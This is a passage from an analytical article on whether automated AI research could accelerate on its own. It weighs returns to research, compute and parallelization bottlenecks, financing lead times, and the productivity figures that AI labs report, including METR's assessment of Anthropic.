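| $40,000 | 45 | 70 |
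| $80,000 | 20 | 70 |

In this example, people overtake the agents at about $17,000 of spending, which is the agents' expenditure horizon. A second $20,000 spent on agents would gain only half an apple. The best plan is to spend about the first $7,000 on agents and the rest on people.

In the model, each new generation of agents reaches higher branches. Progress jumps when a new model comes out and then returns to the human pace. This is different from the models behind the case for runaway growth, in which better AI raises the pace of research for as long as it is in use. Two measurements could distinguish them:

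- Run the same agent again from the point where it stopped. If it gains much less than the first time, it has probably picked most of the apples it can reach.
- Compare the percentage gain from an hour of human work before and after agents have done their part. Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts no change.

The overall record of progress is less useful for this purpose, because companies release new models so often that many small jumps could look like a smooth acceleration. People also make discoveries that give agents new things to improve, and they use AI in their own work.

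The evidence so far only partly fits the model. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stalled early, as the model predicts. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars. Their returns were diminishing, but they had not yet reached a plateau. The stable cost of human records doesn't support the model either, because METR's AI judge estimated how long an engineer would need, not how long the contributor took with AI help.

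Progress in a later experiment looks more like a plateau. In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents spent four days improving the later stages of a model's training. Their best score reached about 50 after $1,100, about 60 after $2,400 and 66 after roughly $10,000. The gain per doubling of spending fell from about nine points to three. However, test scores can also flatten because the remaining questions are harder, so these results don't cleanly measure how much the agents can improve training.

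Runaway growth is possible in Cunningham and Shetty's model. If the improvements found by one generation of agents make the next generation more capable, the outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents' ability. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Nobody has measured how the remaining improvements are distributed by difficulty.

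### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the past efficiency gains that estimates of r attribute to research may have come from larger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. All the improvements they could test or find in the literature together gave less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

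In one study, the largest gains grew with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth as much computing power as its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a gain of about 350-fold from the transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale bring the total to about 3,400-fold.

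The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This percentage relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The reconstruction is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it is meant to explain. Better training data or many small improvements might account for the difference.

If gains depend on scale, part of the past growth in efficiency came from larger computing budgets, which grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that makes no further discoveries and only trains larger and larger models of one modern design. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

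A software loop on fixed hardware wouldn't get any of this extra growth, so dividing past efficiency growth by past research growth probably overstates its r. The loop could still succeed, because AI researchers with today's very large computers might find another change as important as the transformer. But progress might then come in a few large jumps with long gaps between them, which is hard to describe with a constant r.

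The speedrun is also limited as evidence about leading models because it uses a model with only 124 million parameters. Muon worked on much larger models too, but other tricks from the speedrun may not. Some changes might help only at large scale, and a contest like this would miss them.

### How fast efficiency grows each year

Estimates of yearly progress differ because they measure different things.

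| What researchers measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to match GPT-2 (two analyses cited by METR) | 1.6 to 1.7-fold | 16 to 18 months |
| Speed in the NanoGPT speedrun since January 2025 | about 2-fold | 12 months |
| Training efficiency, 2012 to 2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level, 2019 to 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | about 2.5-fold | 9 months |
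| Training efficiency, 2012 to 2023 (Epoch AI) | 2.8-fold | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Cost of running a language model of a given ability since 2021 (Forethought) | about 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The last figure is high partly because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Training time has also fallen faster than the number of calculations, because engineers have gotten the same chips to do more calculations per second. Epoch AI's estimate is the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. They cite an argument that this estimate is about ten times too high because models with better algorithms also tended to use more computing power.

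Some of the figures could also be too low. The estimates of training efficiency cover only pretraining, so they leave out progress in later training, such as teaching models to reason step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning alone was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although reasoning models cost more to run.

These differences are large enough to change the forecast. If research input grew by a steady 70% a year, for example, r would be about 0.9 with steady efficiency growth of 1.6-fold a year, 1.4 with 2.1-fold growth and 2 with 2.8-fold growth. The loop would slow down in the first case and speed up in the other two. All three growth rates come from published models or public contests, and Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

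## Whether computing power and parallel work hold research back

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, which a software loop on fixed hardware can't increase, and enough separate tasks to keep them all usefully busy. A shortage of either could stop the loop from accelerating even if r is above 1. Forecasters who use r usually assume that adding AI researchers is enough to speed up research.

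### More researchers on the same computers

Once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at their current pace would increase the automated workforce 100-fold, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). How much this would speed up research depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

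F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the labour of people and AI systems. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much computing power matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to Burtsev's σ), describes how a company that minimises its costs responds to prices: if computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the company will use σ% more computing power per unit of labour. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

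The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and computing power stays at 1, with equal weights (γ = 1/2).

| Labour | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | σ = 1 | Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 2 |

If labour can easily substitute for computing power, 100 times as much labour gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30 times as much research. If it substitutes poorly, the result is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times as much, and no number of researchers can more than double the pace. Genewein and colleagues think it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. Poor substitution doesn't require that assumption, since nearly doubling the pace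 of research is not a negligible effect.

Substitution also changes the growth exponent. If F replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation, then p = 1 − β + λs, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. In all three columns s starts at 0.5, so with λ = 1 and β = 0.4 all three loops start with p = 1.1. With easy substitution p climbs towards 1.6, and at σ = 1 it stays at 1.1. With poor substitution it drops to 1 by the time labour has grown by 50% and keeps falling towards 0.6. Because the loops start with the same s, we could not distinguish them by measuring how research responds to slightly more labour today.

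Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a software loop on fixed hardware runs away:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual one, that r is above 1.
- If σ equals 1, r must be above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights.
- If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

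### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared each company's computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices. σ is above 1 if companies increase computing power per employee by more than 1% when computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages.

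They did this in two ways. One version assumes that researchers need computing power in general. The other assumes that they need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so it adjusts for the computing power those runs use.

| Estimate of σ | Computing power in general | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result (standard error) | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
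| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were exactly 0, adding researchers would achieve nothing without also adding experiments.

The two versions conflict because computing became much cheaper while training runs became much larger. Suppose wages stay constant, computing becomes 10 times cheaper and the largest training runs grow 100-fold. An experiment at 1% of the size of those runs then costs 10 times as much as before. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing. If research depends on computing power in general, the company is moving money towards the input that got cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace another. If research depends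 on near-frontier experiments, the company is moving money towards the input that got more expensive, as companies do when other inputs can't replace it.

The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training computing as on research computing in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so once they adjust for training computing, only staff numbers still vary. They warn that the estimate in the right-hand column could be badly wrong.

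Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

The left-hand column has problems too. If computing power in general were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but the adjustment moves it from 2.58 to −0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, unlike the 2.58. This difference may not matter much in practice, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still allows research to become over 300 times as fast.

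### Whether experiments have to be large

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so F in the formula above doubles whatever the value of σ, and the usual threshold of r = 1 applies again. But if experiments have to stay in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms don't increase their number. Chips that could train 100 models at 1% of the largest run's size can still train only 100, although each model is better. Much of the dispute about σ is therefore about how large experiments need to be.

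Some evidence suggests that large experiments matter. After reviewing the literature and running small tests, a University of Chicago team concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the biggest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Davidson replies that the world can already run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the global supply of AI computing power. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against a σ close to 0. It is weaker if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues think, because a slowdown in discovery could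 then have gone unnoticed.

AI researchers with better judgement might also need fewer experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they concern the effect of having better researchers, which economic estimates of σ leave out because they measure only the effect of having more workers.

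Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling may be far away. The next table again uses equal weights and fixed computing power.

| σ | Speed of research with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | none |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with one estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson finds the limits they imply for the speed of AI progress hard to believe. If σ were 0.7, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make AI software progress only about six times as fast, even though they could improve every part of the process, from the ideas to the code. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. In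 that range, a shortage of computing power would matter little at first but a lot once labour had grown by several powers of ten.

Davidson also points out that the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. That is a reason to distrust any extrapolation to a 100,000-fold change, including a hopeful one. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to 1 than short-run ones, possibly because industries gradually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. Overall, he put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computing within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40%.

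### Tests that could settle it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill show how much r depends on the answer. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while AI software became about three times as efficient each year. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. But in a loop on fixed hardware, only labour grows. At σ = 1, r must therefore be multiplied by labour's share of one third, which reduces it to about 0.32. The same correction puts all their other estimates of r below 1.

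They think that theory and historical data have little more to offer and propose experiments instead:

- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, labour can replace much of the computing power.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in larger ones. If most of them still work, researchers can rely on small experiments.
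- Measure how much past progress came from better training data instead of better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most of it came from data, although AI systems might also improve the data.

Assigning budgets at random would avoid a basic problem with Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that companies chose their own mix of staff and computing power for reasons outsiders cannot fully observe. Testing algorithms at the largest scale is harder, because it takes as much computing power as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

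Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function because their test needs only the current elasticity of research to AI capability. Companies could track this elasticity over time, which would show whether a bottleneck was starting to slow research, but not whether one would appear later. Recent theoretical work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves experimental computing to future research.

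### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of computing power, researchers can get in one another's way. Jones's equation accounts for this with λ, which is constant, so each doubling of the workforce carries the same penalty however large the workforce gets. If λ is 0.7, a million times as many researchers make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 33 minutes, which is less time than many single experiments take.

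Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a limit that depends on the tools available at the time. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

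Trammell formally assumes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs themselves or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. If R researchers are available and current tools can keep up to B researchers usefully busy, the effective number is the smaller of R and B. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are one technology that raises B.

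The outcome depends on how quickly B rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- B rises at least as fast as the number of researchers. The limit never matters, and the usual result survives.
- B rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself advances. Growth still explodes, but later.
- B rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

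A simple version of the power-law rule illustrates the differences. Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency doubles, and that there are just enough tools to keep the first researchers busy. The first doubling takes a year.

| Rise in B with each doubling of efficiency | Exponent p | Ten doublings take | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 1.5 | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
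| 62% | 1.2 | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 41% | 1 | 10 years | never |

With a rise of less than 41%, growth would be slower than exponential. An explosion in Trammell's model still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. The historical record also doesn't show how fast B can rise when needed. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers, not of ways to coordinate them, so the limit may never have been tested by anything like a 100-fold increase.

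He gives two reasons for the limit. First, many computations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. This also limits how short the generation time can become. Second, researchers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible version of a model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and a device that stored them all would be too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

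The other reason is that researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. New copies of an AI system can start with everything the others have learned, and they can share code and records without years of training, so switching from people to AI could cause a large one-off jump in B. But today's copies tend to produce similar ideas, as Lambert also observed. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones.

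He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. Comparing groups over the same period separates the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly B can rise. Nobody has yet published such measurements for AI research at a leading company.

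### Buying more computing power

A company whose research is short of computing power can buy more if its AI earns enough money. This creates another feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for chips, and the chips help to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues find that algorithmic efficiency shows self-sustaining acceleration if three contributions add up to more than 1:

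- the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms;
- revenue spent on training computing and data, which makes AI better directly;
- revenue spent on computing power for research, which leads to better algorithms.

Suppose making AI 1% better raises revenue by 0.8%, spending on chips rises in proportion, and 1% more training computing makes AI 0.5% better. The original 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.4% improvement through training (0.8 × 0.5). If the software loop adds another 0.4% and research computing adds 0.3%, the total is 1.1%. Growth accelerates because this exceeds the original 1%, although none of the three would be enough alone.

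Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already benefit from this loop, but they expect it to be slower than the software loop. Customers also use some of the computing power they fund. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (April 2026) described stricter usage limits and frequent outages at Anthropic as demand exceeded supply. The head of a cloud company had said that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

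Money seems to be less of an obstacle for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of the leading companies' computing power. These companies have also been able to grow faster than the world's total supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this can't last, because once they own a large share, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. The industry's capital spending is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

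Larger investments also take longer to produce usable computing power. Epoch AI estimated these lead times using figures up to mid-2025.

| What a company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
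| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are also likely to expand in steps and wait to see the returns from each before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay those decisions too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

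Lead times can shrink when a company is determined enough. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might one day speed up construction. Epoch AI still expected lead times to lengthen, though possibly by only four months for each tenfold increase, less than in its main forecast.

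## What the AI laboratories' own figures show

Whether AI research can accelerate on its own depends on quantities that only AI companies can observe directly, such as how much a new model speeds up their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combined the few published figures into a rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength. The estimate was a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, but one plausible change to the inputs would raise it above that level. Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests the loop has since become stronger.

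### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- The returns to research, r. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments had all roughly tripled each year.
- The elasticity of research effort to AI capability, written here as ε (epsilon).
- The elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency. This is about 6.5 if capability means e^ECI.

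Acceleration sustains itself if:

r × ε × 6.5 > 1

With r = 1, ε has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because capability is e^ECI, ε is the rise in the natural logarithm of research effort for each ECI point, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

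To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers were reporting that they got four times as much done with AI as without it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so ε is 1.39/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required researchers to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

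With these values the product is 0.56, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to 0.56% more research effort. In the models of runaway growth, where AI does all the research, the same gain leads to 1% more. If β is 0.5, for example, the growth exponent p is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.78, and growth is slower than exponential unless outside inputs keep rising.

### How far the estimate could move

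Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
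| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

The estimated ε of 0.087 is below the required value in the first four rows but meets it in the last. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, r would be 0.68 and ε would have to reach 0.23.

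The fourfold gain is probably too high. It is the median answer from a poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. The staff were describing their own tasks, but research effort also includes experiments that take the same time however fast people work. Their answers were also about working with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

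However, the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points made researchers only 10% more productive, the last eight must have made them 3.6 times as productive, which is over 17% per point and above the threshold.

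A company's accounts offer another way to estimate ε. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more AI workers. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI workers shows how much a 1% increase in their number would add to research. With a share of one half, ε would be between 0.075 and 0.15. Even at 30%, ε reaches the threshold only if the share is about half. No company has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI workers compared with staff and experiments.

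### What the companies measure

Anthropic published the first four figures in the table below in June 2026. The fifth comes from its September index of automated research, as reported by Mint. The sixth is from OpenAI, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. All six are the companies' own numbers.

| Figure | Reported change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Share of the lines added to Anthropic's codebase |
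| Code per engineer | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Lines added per day, whatever their value |
| Training-code test | 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | How much faster Claude makes a small training program |
| Next-step test | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | How often Claude suggests a better next step than a researcher took |
| Research led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Share of work that Claude mostly completes while a person supervises |
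| OpenAI's coding models | 100-fold rise in six months | Share of research computing used to run them |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it took 40% of the time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already noticed that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

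The training-code test is closer to research, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on it. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the program was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as the gain on a real training run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best AI agent gained about 1.5%.

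The next-step test uses 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the models' suggestions. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. The 64% result therefore shows that Claude can often correct a poor decision, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

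In its most ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

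The September index is based on internal work records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work, and the share rises to over 90% if work it did under close direction is included. These shares don't measure how much faster research went. Even if the work led by Claude had taken no time, research as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, provided everything else took as long as before.

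OpenAI's 100-fold rise is also a rise in a share, so the share must have been 1% or less six months earlier. The rise shows that the company considers its coding models worth a lot more computing power, but it doesn't measure what they discovered. In September, OpenAI added that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). This claim is about the length of tasks, and it could be true even if the company's research as a whole had not become much faster.

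### Public trends and Naam's argument

If the loop were already accelerating AI progress, ECI scores should rise by more points each year than the year before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, a gain of about 17 points a year. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and came out at most 17 months later, a gain of at least 11 points a year. Neither comparison suggests that the pace has doubled, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

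METR's time horizons are harder to interpret. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. The first increase took 21 months and the second about 12, so the doubling time fell from about six months to about four. Anthropic also reports a fall, from seven months to four, but in its own three examples the doubling time gets longer. The horizon grows 22-fold in the first year, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half, and eightfold in the second, to 12 hours.

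Results from later models can't settle the question because METR's tasks are too short for them. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it was not unreasonable to expect horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR would need longer tasks to measure horizons of that length.

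In September 2026 Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it would need to be only 1.8 times as strong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress had sped up. AI had reached a higher level but was still improving at the same rate.

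Under the power-law rule, tripling staff and computing power each year would make the percentage growth rate climb if p were 1 or more. The steady rate Naam observed therefore supports a value of p below 1 for the recent past, when people still did most of the research. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much more of it.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a faster rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining test scores of released and unreleased models, training computing and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI. The 95%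 confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR is confident that the computing power used for training had not begun to grow faster, so something else must explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

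Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, so Naam and METR may both have been right about the data they had.

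Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

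If the figure of 1.9 is right and the growth of training computing hasn't changed, algorithmic efficiency must be growing about 31-fold a year. This follows from Cunningham and colleagues' formula, which treats training computing and algorithmic efficiency as interchangeable. If training computing grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the ECI should rise by 6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or about 17 points a year, which matches the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The lower estimate of 1.4 times that rate requires efficiency to grow about 8.5-fold a year, and 1.1 times requires only about 4-fold.

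Anthropic's staff reported even larger gains. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, with r = 1, the loop meets the threshold only if a gain of less than about 4.5 ECI points doubles research effort. At 1.9 times the earlier pace of 17 points a year, Anthropic would gain 4.5 points in about seven weeks. The reported gain doubled over a few months, so even by these very high self-reports, the loop is probably somewhat below the threshold.

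Anthropic's safety policy contains a different threshold, for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment, but concluded from that assessment that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

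Until November, Anthropic's position was that it had not met the threshold. In an early version of its share prospectus, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

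### Why faster progress does not show that p is above 1

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, which can increase without self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that would continue if staff and computing power stopped growing. For example, if p were 1/2 and outside inputs began to raise k by 20% a year instead of 10%, capability's percentage growth rate would eventually double without any change in p.

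METR's finding about training computing removes one such explanation but leaves others. In August 2026, Anthropic was running about 30,000 AI agents at any one time on its main internal platform, and that number depends on how many chips the company has. A company that doubles its agents by buying twice as many chips has raised k, not p. The models that power these agents are also more capable partly because of larger training runs. AI can therefore cause most of the acceleration, as METR guesses, even if the loop cannot sustain it on fixed hardware.

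The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but according to Noahpinion, they also find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. If so, part of the faster progress came from faster-growing budgets.

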